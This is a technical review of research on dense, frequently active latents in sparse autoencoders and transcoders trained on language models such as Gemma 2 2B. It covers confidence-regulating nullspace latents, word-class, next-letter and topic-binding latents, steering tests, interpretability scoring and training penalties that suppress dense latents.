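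Entropy neurons do not seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) used weights to select the ten most likely entropy neurons in each model, and found that base and post-trained versions largely share them, with very similar weight statistics. Post-training is therefore unlikely to create new entropy neurons. But the same neurons could still fire more or less strongly after post-training, which comparing weights would not detect.

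Other results suggest that these neurons do more than set confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studied cases in which the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. Fixing the entropy neurons at their average value switched the model between these two sources more often than doing the same to 100 random sets of neurons. Dividing all logits by one number cannot change which token is most likely, so if the models always chose the most likely token, the switches must have come from the neurons' direct effect on the logits.

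Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives a reason why even a small direct effect could matter. Xu tested ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models by replacing the part of the final vector in the bottom 5 per cent of singular directions with its average. The logits moved less than under random changes of the same length, but the effects on the prediction and the loss were several times as large. This happens because a singular value weights every token in the vocabulary equally, while a prediction usually depends on a few plausible tokens, and the leading candidates differ a good deal along these directions. If "cup" and "glass" are almost tied, a tiny change in the difference between their logits can reverse their order.

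Xu's finding shows that directions with small singular values can still strongly affect the prediction. It does not overturn the results for individual neurons, because Stolfo and colleagues measured each neuron's direct effect with the divisor frozen. They also defined the nullspace more narrowly, as roughly the last 1 per cent of directions, and an entropy neuron adds one fixed vector, whereas Xu replaced everything in the band. Most of the excess loss Xu found came from a tenth of the documents. Such direct effects may partly explain why normalization accounts for so little of what entropy neurons do in Pythia, one of the model families Xu tested, but nobody has checked.

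### Nullspace latents in Gemma 2 2B

If models use the nullspace to regulate confidence, an SAE trained on the last layer should learn latents for it. A workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, linked dense latents to a subspace of the unembedding matrix, and Sun and colleagues examined the link in detail in Gemma 2 2B. For every latent in the layer 25 SAE, they computed what share of its encoder direction's length lies in the last ten singular directions of the unembedding, and they called the latent nullspace-aligned if this share was above 0.2.

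The cutoff is not strict, since a share of 0.2 in length is only 4 per cent of the squared length, but a random direction would have only about 0.4 per cent of its squared length in any ten of the stream's 2,304 dimensions. In this SAE, 99.6 per cent of latents fall below the cutoff. About 60 are above it, and 75 per cent of these nullspace-aligned latents are dense. Those dense latents make up 40 per cent of all the dense latents in the SAE, which implies that fewer than 1 per cent of the SAE's latents are dense overall.

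Sun and colleagues tested the latents with a share above 0.3, taking one from each antipodal pair, on 10,000 tokens of web text. To ablate each latent, they set the stream's component along its decoder direction to that of the SAE's fixed bias vector, which removes only the variation. Some of these ablations changed the output's entropy far more than ablating any of 50 randomly chosen latents typically did. Ablating latent 14325 had by far the largest effect, and it lowered the entropy. The change was much smaller when they froze the normalization's divisor, so this direction appears to work the same way as the entropy neurons.

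The combined activation of latent 14325 and its antipodal partner, latent 13748, correlates strongly with output entropy. Together with the ablation, this correlation suggests that the model uses the pair's direction to produce some of the uncertainty in its output. The correlation alone could mean that the direction only reflects uncertainty that arises elsewhere.

A pair of latents pointing in opposite directions can track entropy if the component along this direction is usually large and of one sign. A vector's length depends on the square of each component, so if this component averaged zero, a large positive value and a large negative one would lengthen the vector equally, and both would raise the entropy. In the table above, a nullspace component that is normally $\sqrt{3}$ gives an entropy of 1.02. A rise to 3 increases the entropy to 1.07, and a fall to 1 reduces it to 0.95. The SAE's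 bias could supply the usual amount, one latent the increases and the other the decreases. This is an inference from the mechanism, and measuring the component's average value could confirm it.

### Why example texts do not reveal the function

Nullspace-aligned latents are hard to interpret by the usual method of reading texts in which they fire. A model may be uncertain after "the", after a comma, or after "a man named". A reader who sees those tokens highlighted will find no shared meaning or grammatical role, because the similarity is in how uncertain the model is about the next token, which the text does not show. A language model that writes explanations from such excerpts has the same problem. Displaying the output entropy at each token might make the pattern easy to see.

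The other common method is to list the tokens that a latent promotes. Sun and colleagues found that for nullspace-aligned latents, these are typically uninterpretable, "under-trained" tokens, which hardly appeared in training. This is probably because the direction barely changes the logits of ordinary tokens, so unusual tokens top the list. Both methods would make latent 14325 look like noise. Ablation reveals its function because it measures the effect on the whole output distribution, and freezing the divisor then shows the route by which the latent has that effect.

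The evidence is strongest for this one pair, and lying in the nullspace does not establish that a latent has this function. Sun and colleagues report that ablating some of the other nullspace-aligned latents hardly changed the entropy, and they suggest that these latents track other internal signals. Xu's results suggest that some may also help decide between the leading candidates. Swapping the probabilities of "cup" and "glass" would change the prediction but leave the entropy unchanged, so an experiment that measures only entropy would not detect this.

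## Latents for word classes, next letters and the current topic

Some of the most frequently active latents, unlike nullspace-aligned latents, are easy to identify from example texts because they respond to punctuation or word classes. Others have a recognizable effect on the next token, although the tokens they fire on seem to have nothing in common. The middle layers of Gemma 2 2B also contain dense latents that seem to follow the topic of a text, but their function is much less certain.

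### Word classes in a cross-layer transcoder

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary findings, describes the ten densest latents in a cross-layer transcoder trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers found plausible readings for six of the ten, though they had often assumed that such latents were noise. The densest fires on content words, the words such as nouns and verbs that carry most of a sentence's meaning. The second densest fires where a sentence is unlikely to end. Others fire on newlines, on commas, and at possible ends of sentences or clauses.

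Even the densest latents in a dictionary may fall below 0.1, the usual cutoff for calling a latent dense. About one token in twenty in English prose is a comma, so a latent that fired on every comma and nothing else would have a density of about 0.05. A latent that fired on all content words would be far denser.

The transcoder has 30 million latents, and Anthropic found it surprising that any interpretable dense latents remained in a dictionary that large. Larger dictionaries tend to divide a broad latent into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Suppose that half of all tokens are content words and that one latent fires on all of them. It adds 0.5 to the average number of latents active per token. A hundred narrower latents, each covering a different hundredth of the content words, would also add 0.5 in total, but the reconstruction would be more accurate because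 each could have its own decoder direction. The average could fall further if the dictionary already had a latent for the word "bridge". That latent's decoder direction could include whatever all content words share, so no separate latent for content words would have to fire on it.

Because the broad latents survived anyway, the researchers suspect that all ten have an interpretable role. Their survival suggests that they contribute something narrower latents cannot easily supply. This might be a component whose size varies between occurrences of a word, so that a fixed direction for "bridge" could not include the right amount each time. But a latent can improve a reconstruction without having a short description, and the researchers suggest that some of the four unexplained latents may make sense only in combination with others.

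The six readings come from inspecting texts, which can mislead. Another note in the same collection discusses latents that seemed, in the published examples, to be about making bombs. When the researchers tried more varied prompts, one was more active on the username "bombayrocks" than on "How to make a bomb". A reading also describes when a latent fires, which may not show what it adds to the model's computation. The latents for content words, newlines and commas fire on very different tokens, yet they write fairly similar vectors, with cosine similarities of about 0.5. Unlike dense SAE latents, they do not form antipodal pairs. The word-class readings therefore pass the first test for a clean function, but the second would require predictions on new text, and the third would require interventions.

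### Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in Gemma 2 2B

Sun and colleagues measured how well word classes predict the firing of dense latents in Gemma 2 2B. They used the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English in which linguists labelled each word with its part of speech. After merging similar labels, such as those for singular and plural nouns, they recorded the latents' activity on 10,000 sentences, or about 200,000 tokens.

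Most single categories, including verbs, articles, prepositions and conjunctions, predicted firing poorly. Nouns and proper nouns together did better. The researchers then combined nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one category of "meaningful words", which predicted firing with an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in the early layers.

AUC (area under the curve) is a standard measure of how well a predictor separates two groups. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. When the predictor is a yes-or-no category, it reduces to the average of two fractions:

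$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{meaningful} \mid \text{fires}) + P(\text{not meaningful} \mid \text{silent})\big]$$

Very different latents can reach 0.8. The table shows three invented examples on 1,000 tokens, half of them meaningful words. The last two columns compare the rule "it fires only on meaningful words" with a guess that ignores the text and always gives the more common answer.

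| Density | Meaningful words on which it fires | Other tokens on which it fires | AUC | Accuracy of the rule | Accuracy of the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.80 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 200 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 0.81 | 70% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 100 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 0.78 | 60% | 90% |

All three exceed 0.75, the cutoff that Sun and colleagues used to classify latents as meaningful-word latents. The category describes the first one fairly well. The third fires only on meaningful words but does not fire on four fifths of them, so predicting that it fires on every meaningful word is much less accurate than predicting that it never fires. Such a latent needs a narrower description. Latent 7507 in layer 3, for example, fires selectively on proper nouns in a text that Sun and colleagues show.

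Many of the real latents are probably closer to the third case than to the first. In some of layers 0 to 4, the number of latents with densities just above 0.05 or 0.1 rises sharply. Sun and colleagues attribute this largely to latents related to parts of speech. They found no such rise above 0.2 or 0.3.

A pair of latents in layer 2 shows another mismatch. Latent 15089 fires on words with a lot of meaning, while its opposite, latent 13092, fires on function words such as "the", "in" and "a" but also on proper nouns. Sun and colleagues count proper nouns as meaningful, so the model's division seems to differ from theirs. Meaningful-word latents also often pass the test for another class. The researchers nearly always gave these latents the other label because they had less confidence in the meaningful-word test.

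Still, a latent for content words is unlikely to be peculiar to one dictionary. Anthropic notes that its densest latent resembles two latents in *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper by Sun and colleagues, so an SAE and a transcoder trained on different models learned similar latents. An intervention could show whether a model uses the distinction between content and function words. For instance, researchers could give a function word the activation of a content word and check whether later attention heads then process it as a content word.

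### Letters of the next token

In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, some latents raise or lower the scores of many tokens that begin with the same letter. Sun and colleagues found these "alphabet latents" from the weights alone. They multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, which gives the latent's direct effect on every token's logit, and took the 100 tokens it promotes most and the 100 it suppresses most. They counted a latent as an alphabet latent if at least 90 tokens in either list began with the same character, ignoring spaces.

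This search found 114 latents in layer 25. Only 21 of them have a density above 0.1, but these make up about 20 per cent of the dense latents in that layer. No earlier layer has dense alphabet latents. The table gives some of Sun and colleagues' examples.

| Latent | Initial letter | Density | Share of the top 100 tokens with that letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15287 | R | 0.16 | 98% |
| 30 | T | 0.16 | 99% |
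| 2651 | U | 0.11 | 93% |
| 357 | B, mostly followed by R | 0.006 | 91% |
| 12114 | S, mostly followed by L | 0.006 | 95% |

The latents for a single letter are about 20 times as dense as those for a two-letter beginning. Sun and colleagues regard this as feature splitting, in which the SAE learns narrower latents for common letter combinations. The split is incomplete because the SAE also has broad latents for single letters.

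Suppose such a latent raises the logit of every token beginning with R by 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged. This multiplies the odds that the next token begins with R by $e$, about 2.7. A combined probability of 5 per cent for these tokens becomes 12.5 per cent, and their ranking relative to one another stays the same. Only the final normalization and the unembedding follow layer 25, so the latent's effect varies little between texts except in strength.

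The firing pattern is much harder to describe. As with nullspace-aligned latents, the highlighted tokens need not have anything in common, since a word beginning with R can follow almost any other. Latent 2651 cannot fire only before words that begin with U, because its density is 0.11 and far fewer than 11 per cent of English words begin with that letter. If it promotes such words, it must often fire where one could come next but does not. A latent that suppresses them could reasonably fire often, since the next word usually does not begin with U.

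Readers can tell from a description of an alphabet latent's output what happens when the latent fires, but not when it will fire. The description "fires when tokens beginning with R are more likely than usual" would cover both. One could test it by comparing the latent's activation with the total probability the model gives those tokens when the latent's contribution is removed. Without that removal, the latent could create the correlation by itself.

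Even the output description needs more evidence. A list of 100 tokens covers 0.04 per cent of Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000, and the ranking does not show how much each token's logit changes. Many entries are fragments, such as "rb" or "TC", and the latent for R may do little for an ordinary word like "river". The unembedding matrix may also account for part of the pattern. If it gives similar vectors to tokens that share a letter, any direction that promotes one of them will promote the rest. Output vectors can also be misleading. Neuron 417 in Pythia 410M, a token-frequency neuron, has an output vector that suggests the opposite of its effect on confidence. Removing the variation along a letter's direction and measuring the probability of all tokens with that letter would address most of these doubts.

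### Latents that follow the topic

Some dense latents in the middle layers stay active for many tokens in a row. Sun and colleagues compared the average length of these runs with the length expected by chance. If a latent fired independently on each token with probability $p$, its runs would average $1/(1-p)$ tokens, or 1.25 tokens at a density of 0.2. They set aside the latents whose long runs could be due to position in the text.

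Within one text, the remaining latents often fire on passages about a specific subject, and the active member of an antipodal pair often changes when the subject changes. In another text the same pair divides different subjects:

| Pair | Text | First latent fires on | Second latent fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12: 7541 and 2009 | 1 | Facts about a casino | The search for a buyer |
| | 2 | Healthcare | A press conference |
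| Layer 13: 15275 and 11449 | 1 | Children's mental health | Mentions of a podcast |
| | 2 | A restaurant chain's promotions | Financial measures |
| Layer 12: 14906 and 14599 | 1 | Descriptions of a game | The teams, winning and losing |
| | 2 | Text and numbers about sunrise | Years or locations |

When an SAE splits one line between two latents, each end can still have a fixed meaning, as in the example of male versus female in *AbsTopK*. In the pairs above, neither end has such an obvious meaning.

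Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions work like registers, the slots where a processor holds the values it is currently using. The two sides of the line would stand for two different ideas, and the current text would determine which ones. For this reason, they call the latents context-binding. Earlier research found mechanisms that language models use to track which attribute belongs to which entity in a text, and the researchers suggest that dense directions might do something similar for topics.

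Written explanations of these latents fit this idea. Sun and colleagues gave a language model five passages on which latent 7541 fired and asked what the passages had in common. The answers were specific when all five passages came from one text, such as the band Greta Van Fleet or the *Beautiful Creatures* books, but vague when they came from five different texts, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". The researchers note that this is weak evidence, since explanations of any latent may too closely fit the text its examples come from.

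If the idea is right, researchers who look at passages from many texts would wrongly dismiss such latents. Gao and colleagues often found two opposing latents among the ten densest in GPT-2 small, and the less dense one always seemed uninterpretable to them. This may be a similar case, and they might have judged that latent differently if they had looked at several passages from a single text.

### The steering experiment

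To test whether the directions affect what the model writes, Sun and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B along them:

1. They gave the model a text of at least 400 tokens from RedPajama, an open collection of training data, ending just after a newline.
2. They collected the phrases in that text on which either latent of a pair had fired for at least five tokens in a row.
3. The model continued the text without any intervention. A second language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, judged whether the continuation was more like the first latent's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.
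4. The model continued the text twice more, once steered towards each latent. During generation, the researchers removed the last token's component in the subspace that the two latents span. They then added the chosen latent's direction at twice the activation it had previously had in that text.
5. The judge compared the steered continuations with the same phrases.

A flip is a change of verdict between the unsteered and the steered continuation. Sun and colleagues scored each pair by the fraction of its flips that went in the intended direction. They analyzed pairs that had at least 40 flips and included one latent with a density above 0.2, and they required a score above 75 per cent to classify a pair as context-binding. The layer 13 pair in the table above scored 81.5 per cent, and the layer 12 pair of latents 14906 and 14599 scored 76.5 per cent.

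This score leaves out continuations whose verdict did not change. If 400 steered continuations produced 100 flips and 80 of them went the intended way, the score would be 80 per cent, although steering had changed the verdict as intended in only a fifth of the continuations. Counting only flips makes some sense, because a continuation that already favors the intended side cannot flip towards it. But the score measures how reliably flips go in the intended direction, so it can be high even when steering changes few verdicts.

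If steering did nothing, random differences between continuations would still cause flips, about half in each direction. The chance of at least 30 out of 40 independent flips going the intended way would be about 1 in 900. So luck is unlikely to explain the high-scoring pairs as a group, although selecting the best pairs probably exaggerates their scores somewhat.

Sun and colleagues also had the judge compare continuations with phrases from other texts on which the same latents had fired. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, all in layers 12 to 17, the judge answered "unclear" in 2.4 to 5.1 per cent of cases when the phrases came from the same text and in 53.1 to 79.8 per cent when they came from other texts. For example, steering towards latent 7541 in the casino text produces more text about the casino, which is hard to match with phrases about healthcare.

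The flips are better evidence than the gap in unclear verdicts, because both sets of phrases come from the same text and only the steering differs. Steering along an arbitrary direction would probably produce a gap too, since a continuation of a text about a casino will resemble other passages from that text more than passages from elsewhere, with or without steering.

### Other explanations of the same results

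Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the latents might instead represent an abstract property that is hard to name. In the table above, latent 7541 fires on facts about a casino and on healthcare, and latent 2009 fires on the search for a buyer and on a press conference. The first could represent "background about the subject" and the second "current events". Such readings are easy to find after seeing two texts and may fail on a third. If they held, the latents would have the same meaning in every text, and the register idea would be unnecessary. Steering towards "current events" in the casino text would lead to the search for a buyer because that is the current event there.

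The directions might also have no special role at all. Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the average stream vectors for the passages on two topics in a text, and let $d$ be any direction of length 1. The two averages will almost never have exactly the same projection onto $d$, so one topic lies further along it. Now suppose that later layers choose between the topics by comparing the current vector $x$ with both averages, so that the preference for topic A is $(m_A - m_B) \cdot x$. Adding $s$ units of $d$ changes this preference by

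$$s\,d \cdot (m_A - m_B)$$

This is positive whenever topic A lies further along $d$ than topic B, and a latent pointing along $d$ is then also more likely to fire on A. Steering towards the latent would therefore favor the topic on which it had fired, whatever direction a researcher chose. Steering would produce correct flips even if the model had no mechanism for binding topics to latents.

The change in preference depends on how much the two topics differ along $d$. A random direction in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically captures only about one forty-eighth of the length of $m_A - m_B$, so steering along it might do very little. A direction along which the stream varies a lot would capture more, and dense latents may lie along such directions. A good control would therefore use directions with similar variance and the same step size, in addition to random ones. Sun and colleagues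 describe no such comparison for the steering experiment. Only some of the dense pairs scored highly, which is some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. However, the high-scoring pairs are in the middle layers, where topic information may be easiest to influence along any direction.

### Whether a role with changing content is a clean function

A unit can have a fixed role even if its content changes with the text. *Controllable Context Sensitivity* (2024) describes a search for a "knob" in language models that determines whether they answer from the given text or from what they learned in training. In one example, the model reads that Paris is in England and must say where Paris is. It should answer England if told to follow the text and France if told to use prior knowledge. Turning such a knob towards the text would produce answers that vary with the prompt, but "follow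 the text" would still be a complete description of its role, because anyone can look up what the text claims.

The description of a context-binding latent, "stands for one of the current topics", does not say which topic, so nearly any pattern of long runs would fit it. A researcher could learn from the first half of a text which latent goes with which topic, then predict the latents' activity in the second half. Accurate predictions would show that the assignment is stable within a text, but the other two explanations also predict this stability. To count as a clean function, the description needs a rule that assigns topics to latents in advance, such as "the first latent stands for the topic that the text introduces first".

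The three explanations make different predictions about texts with two known topics, such as a casino and a hospital:

| Explanation | What determines which latent fires on the casino passages | What steering towards that latent produces |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract property | How the text treats the casino, for example as background or as news | Anything with that property, including new subjects |
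| A line on which topics differ | The casino's place on the line, which is the same in every text | Whichever topic in the text lies further in that direction |
| Binding | An assignment within the text, for example by order of appearance | A return to the topic that the text assigned to that latent |

An experiment could vary the order of the topics separately from how the text treats them. If each topic has a fixed place on a line, the casino will stay on the same side of the hospital in every version. If a topic's place depends on an abstract property instead, the casino will change sides when a background passage becomes a news report, even if the order stays the same. If the model assigns topics by order of appearance, moving the hospital to the front should swap the two latents.

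The researchers would then add the same steering vector to both versions. Because they chose the topics, they could score the continuations by counting words about casinos and hospitals, without a language model as judge. If the vector leads back to the casino in one version and the hospital in the other, a fixed line cannot explain the result.

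## How many dense latents can be explained, and attempts to train them away

Sun and colleagues report explaining less than half of the dense latents they studied in Gemma 2 2B, and some of these explanations, including the one for context-binding latents, are less certain than others. They do not claim that all the remaining latents are interpretable. If the rest have no function, it would make sense to train SAEs without them, and researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to do so. But a latent can also remain unexplained because the usual methods explain narrow latents better than broad ones.

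### What the taxonomy counts as explained

Sun and colleagues use automated tests to assign latents to classes. The table below lists the classes in order of the researchers' confidence in each test, and a latent that passes two tests is assigned to whichever class is listed first. This rule affects the size of each class but not the total number of latents covered.

| Class | What the test measures | Cutoff | Source of the evidence |
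|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the context | Rank correlation with distance from the start of the text | Above 0.4 or below −0.4 | Activity on text |
| Position in the sentence | Rank correlation with distance from the last full stop | Above 0.4 or below −0.4 | Activity on text |
| Alphabet | Share of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens with the same initial character | At least 90% | Weights |
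| Nullspace | Share of the encoder direction's length in the last ten singular directions of the unembedding | Above 0.2 | Weights |
| Context-binding | Share of changed verdicts that go in the steered direction | Above 75% | Steering |
| Position in the paragraph | Rank correlation with distance from the last newline | Above 0.4 or below −0.4 | Activity on text |
| Meaningful words | AUC for predicting firing from the word class | Above 0.75 | Activity on text |
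| Principal component | Cosine similarity with the first principal component | Above 0.75 | Geometry of the activations |

Only the context-binding test involves an intervention, so most latents can be classified in the taxonomy without passing the third test for a clean function. Latents in the principal-component class also lack a description of what they track. The first principal component is the direction along which the model's activations vary most. In the SAEs that Sun and colleagues examined, one antipodal pair of latents consistently reconstructs most of this component, but they could not readily interpret the pair. They had expected dense latents to cover the top few components, which account for much of the variance, but found no other latents with a large share of their length in those components. In layer 12, changing the dictionary size or the number of active latents did not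 remove the pair or produce many more like it.

The share of latents assigned to a class can be larger than the share with a known function. In layer 25, the nullspace and alphabet tests alone could classify up to 60 per cent of the dense latents, but the evidence that nullspace latents regulate confidence is strong for only one pair.

The count can also be too low, because a latent may combine several of the model's own directions, as some sentence and paragraph latents seem to. Suppose a latent's direction is an equal mix of several independent, normally distributed signals, one of which is position. With five signals, the latent's rank correlation with position is about 0.43, which passes the test. With six, it is about 0.39 and the latent goes unclassified, even though the SAE's dense latents together may still carry all the information about position. A measure of how well known quantities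 predict variation in the whole dense subspace would avoid this problem.

Some dense latents may have no single function. Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy combinations of many sparse features, but they have no reliable way to distinguish these from latents that represent one dense feature.

### How dense latents change through the layers

In the early layers, dense latents mostly track position and word class. In the middle layers, more of them seem to follow the content of the text, and in the last layers, most of those identified affect the output. The fraction of latents that are dense hardly changes from layer 5 to layer 23, whatever the density cutoff, then rises in the last two layers.

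Sun and colleagues also compared the directions of dense latents across layers. For each layer, they took the subspace spanned by the decoder directions of all latents with a density above 0.2, then computed the principal angles between every pair of these subspaces. The angles are near 0 degrees where two subspaces share directions and near 90 degrees where they don't. Based on the median angles, the subspaces are similar within layers 0 to 4 and within layers 10 to 22, while those of the last few layers differ from both groups. A density cutoff of 0.1 gives the same groups with less overlap.

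A control measurement used 100 randomly chosen sparse latents from each layer, and the median angles were near 90 degrees for all pairs of layers. Even if two layers had identical dictionaries of 16,384 latents, two random samples of 100 would share less than one latent on average, so this result does not show that sparse latents change more between layers than dense ones do. Matching each sparse latent with its closest counterpart in the other layer would be a fairer comparison. The change in the dense subspace just before the output is still informative, because it coincides with the appearance of the alphabet and nullspace latents.

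### Whether frequent latents are harder to interpret

Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in Gemma 2 9B, very frequent JumpReLU latents tended to be less interpretable than others, though interpretability improved in sparser SAEs. They also found that latents from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs were about equally interpretable, but that result concerns ordinary latents. Five people rated 405 randomly chosen latents, and fewer than 0.06 per cent of the latents in these SAEs fired on more than a tenth of tokens, so the sample would be expected to contain less than one very frequent latent.

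Very frequent latents nevertheless account for a noticeable share of an SAE's activity. If 78 latents in a dictionary of 131,000 each fired on at least a tenth of tokens, an average token would activate at least 7.8 of them. All the SAEs in that comparison had fewer than 100 active latents per token, so 0.06 per cent of the dictionary could produce 8 per cent or more of its activity.

In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) found no relationship between density and interpretability in the latents of MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the model's middle layer. For almost every latent, GPT-4o wrote an explanation from 50 examples, then used it to judge whether the latent was active on up to 200 others. They scored these judgments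 by F1, which combines the fraction of "active" verdicts that are correct with the fraction of active examples found.

Density did not correlate with this score, but the two densest latents that Bouzid and colleagues describe were poorly explained. One is active on 99.3 per cent of tokens and scored 0.40. The other is active on 86.8 per cent and scored 0.67 with an explanation about detailed comparisons with earlier images. On a balanced set of examples, answering "active" every time also gives an F1 of 0.67, so that explanation may have no predictive value. One of the best-explained latents, for a raised half of the diaphragm, is active on 0.03 per cent of tokens and scored 0.97.

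The lack of a correlation is only weak evidence that broad latents are as interpretable as narrow ones, because the method explained few latents of either kind. Only 1.8 per cent scored above 0.75, and 46 per cent scored below 0.5. GPT-4o saw only text, so it could not recognize a latent that responded to something in an X-ray unless the text mentioned it. The researchers had also accidentally reversed a training setting, which seems to have made the latents slightly less interpretable overall.

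Detection scores have a further weakness for dense latents. Bouzid and colleagues compared examples from the strongest fifth of a latent's activations with examples where it was inactive. For the latent with a density of 99.3 per cent, this leaves out the roughly 79 per cent of all tokens on which it is active but below the top fifth.

Work on proteins agrees more closely with the Gemma results. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a model that predicts the structures of proteins from their sequences of amino acids. They mention that almost no latent in the high-frequency band was clearly interpretable, but give no rate for it. Their SAE keeps 256 of its 2,048 latents active at a time, an average density of 12.5 per cent, so by the usual cutoff an average latent would already be dense. (They count a latent as firing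 only above 60 per cent of its maximum, which gives lower frequencies.)

Most of the less frequent latents also failed their test. The researchers showed a language model five stretches of protein, four in which a latent fired and one that did not belong, and asked for the odd one out. Of 141 latents from a lower-frequency band, 17 reached an accuracy of 0.5, compared with 0.2 for guessing. Simple rules based only on the types of the highlighted amino acids did as well as the language model. When the odd stretch had the same most common amino acid as the others, the model's accuracy fell to about 0.15, no better than guessing. A frequent latent that depends on a protein's overall shape or context would therefore look incoherent in this test, even if a biologist could describe it.

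### What explanation scores miss

An auto-interpretation score depends on what the explaining model is shown. Short excerpts hide a token's position in the document, so even a correct description of a position latent would not help the model predict the latent's activity. Bouzid and colleagues avoided much of this problem by showing all the text before the token and the next 100 characters. They also tried to include distance from the start of the input among the patterns in their worked examples for GPT-4o.

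Longer excerpts would not help with a latent whose function is its effect on the output, such as an alphabet latent or one that regulates confidence. A standard score measures only how well a description predicts where the latent fires, and a correct description of its effect may not predict that. Bouzid and colleagues suggest using interventions to find latents that act on the output. A corresponding score would measure how well a description predicts how the output changes when a researcher changes the latent's activation.

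Dense latents also leave few passages without activations to use for comparison. If a latent fired on each token independently with probability one half, only about one 20-token excerpt in a million would contain no activation. Real dense latents often fire in runs, so excerpts without activations are more common than that, but they may be unusual in other ways.

Scores can also be too high. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had a language model predict activations in the same passages it had used to write its explanations, so their scores do not test whether the explanations hold on new text. Even an SAE with random weights had an average correlation clearly above zero. A score therefore means little without comparison to the score of a random latent of similar density.

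### Weighting scores by frequency

Researchers usually report the average score over all latents in an SAE, which gives a latent that fires once in a million tokens as much weight as one that fires on half of them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that this average can mislead. A user who looks at the latents active on a given text wants those latents to be interpretable, and frequent latents make up a larger share of them. The researchers therefore recommended also reporting an average weighted by frequency. If latent $i$ has density $p_i$ and score $s_i$, the weighted score is

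$$\frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Their extreme example is an SAE with $M$ latents and an $N$-dimensional input, where $M$ is much larger than $N$. In this SAE, $M - N$ of the latents each respond to one specific pair of adjacent tokens, which makes them easy to explain. The remaining $N$ latents reconstruct the whole input by themselves, so the SAE has not decomposed it.

As an invented example, let $M$ be 100,000 and $N$ be 2,000. The 98,000 token-pair latents score 0.9 each, and exactly one of them fires on each token. The other 2,000 latents score 0.1 each and fire on every token. The plain average score is 0.88, while the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.10.

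An SAE like this would be easy to recognize, since about 2,000 latents are active on every token. In a more realistic case, the difference between the plain and weighted averages is smaller but still visible. For example, an SAE might have 131,000 latents, with 100 active per token. If 78 latents with a density of 0.2 each score 0.1 and all the others score 0.7, the plain average is 0.70, the same as without those 78 latents, but the weighted average is 0.61.

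The weighted average measures how much of an SAE's activity people can currently explain. It is less suitable for judging whether the SAE has found the model's own features, because it depends heavily on dense latents, whose scores are least reliable. If a position latent scores 0.1 because the excerpts hide position, weighting makes the SAE look worse for having learned it. Replacing that latent with many rare ones that respond to specific words could raise the weighted average but represent the model less accurately.

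### Why an L0 penalty permits dense latents

Smith and colleagues also explained why the usual training method does not prevent dense latents. Averaged over many tokens, the L0 penalty is proportional to the sum of the latents' densities:

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i = \lambda M \bar{p}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the mean density. The penalty depends on the mean and is unaffected by how widely the densities are spread around it.

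For example, if 1,000 latents each fire on 1 per cent of tokens, an average of 10 are active per token. The average is also 10 if 10 latents fire on half of all tokens and the other 990 fire on about 0.5 per cent. Both SAEs incur the same penalty, so training will lead to whichever reconstructs the activations better. A similar argument applies to TopK SAEs, in which $k$ fixes the number of active latents per token but not how evenly activity is spread across the latents.

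This explains why dense latents can survive training, but it does not show that they are artifacts, because each one still has to improve the reconstruction enough to be worth activating. A dense latent could represent something the model uses on many tokens, or it could be a mixture that happens to reduce the error, and the argument does not favor either view.

### The quadratic-frequency penalty

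Rajamanoharan and colleagues had predicted in 2024 that a change to the JumpReLU loss could reduce the number of very frequent latents. They warned that the reconstruction might then become less accurate, perhaps no better than that of Gated SAEs, which have fewer such latents. The DeepMind team tested the idea in 2025 by adding a term that grows with the square of each latent's density. Apart from constant factors, the resulting penalty can be written as

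$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

The researcher chooses the frequency $p_0$. For latents much rarer than $p_0$, the second term is negligible, so the penalty is close to the ordinary L0 penalty. For latents much more frequent than $p_0$, the penalty grows roughly with the square of the density. If $p_0$ is 0.1, a latent with a density of 0.01 receives 1.1 times its ordinary penalty, and one with a density of 0.5 receives six times its ordinary penalty.

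Smith and colleagues considered using the square of the density alone, which would be simpler. But that would put too little pressure on rare latents, since squaring a small density makes it far smaller. The densities would then cluster around their mean, with few rare or frequent latents.

They trained SAEs with 131,000 latents from scratch on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, using instruction-tuning text. They tried two values of $p_0$, aiming to suppress latents that fired on more than about 10 per cent of tokens. They compared the results with standard JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs.

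The penalty removed most of the high-frequency latents and had little visible effect on the rest of the density distribution. With the same number of active latents, the reconstructions were less accurate than those of standard JumpReLU SAEs, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues had feared, but only slightly, and they still compared well with those of TopK and Gated SAEs.

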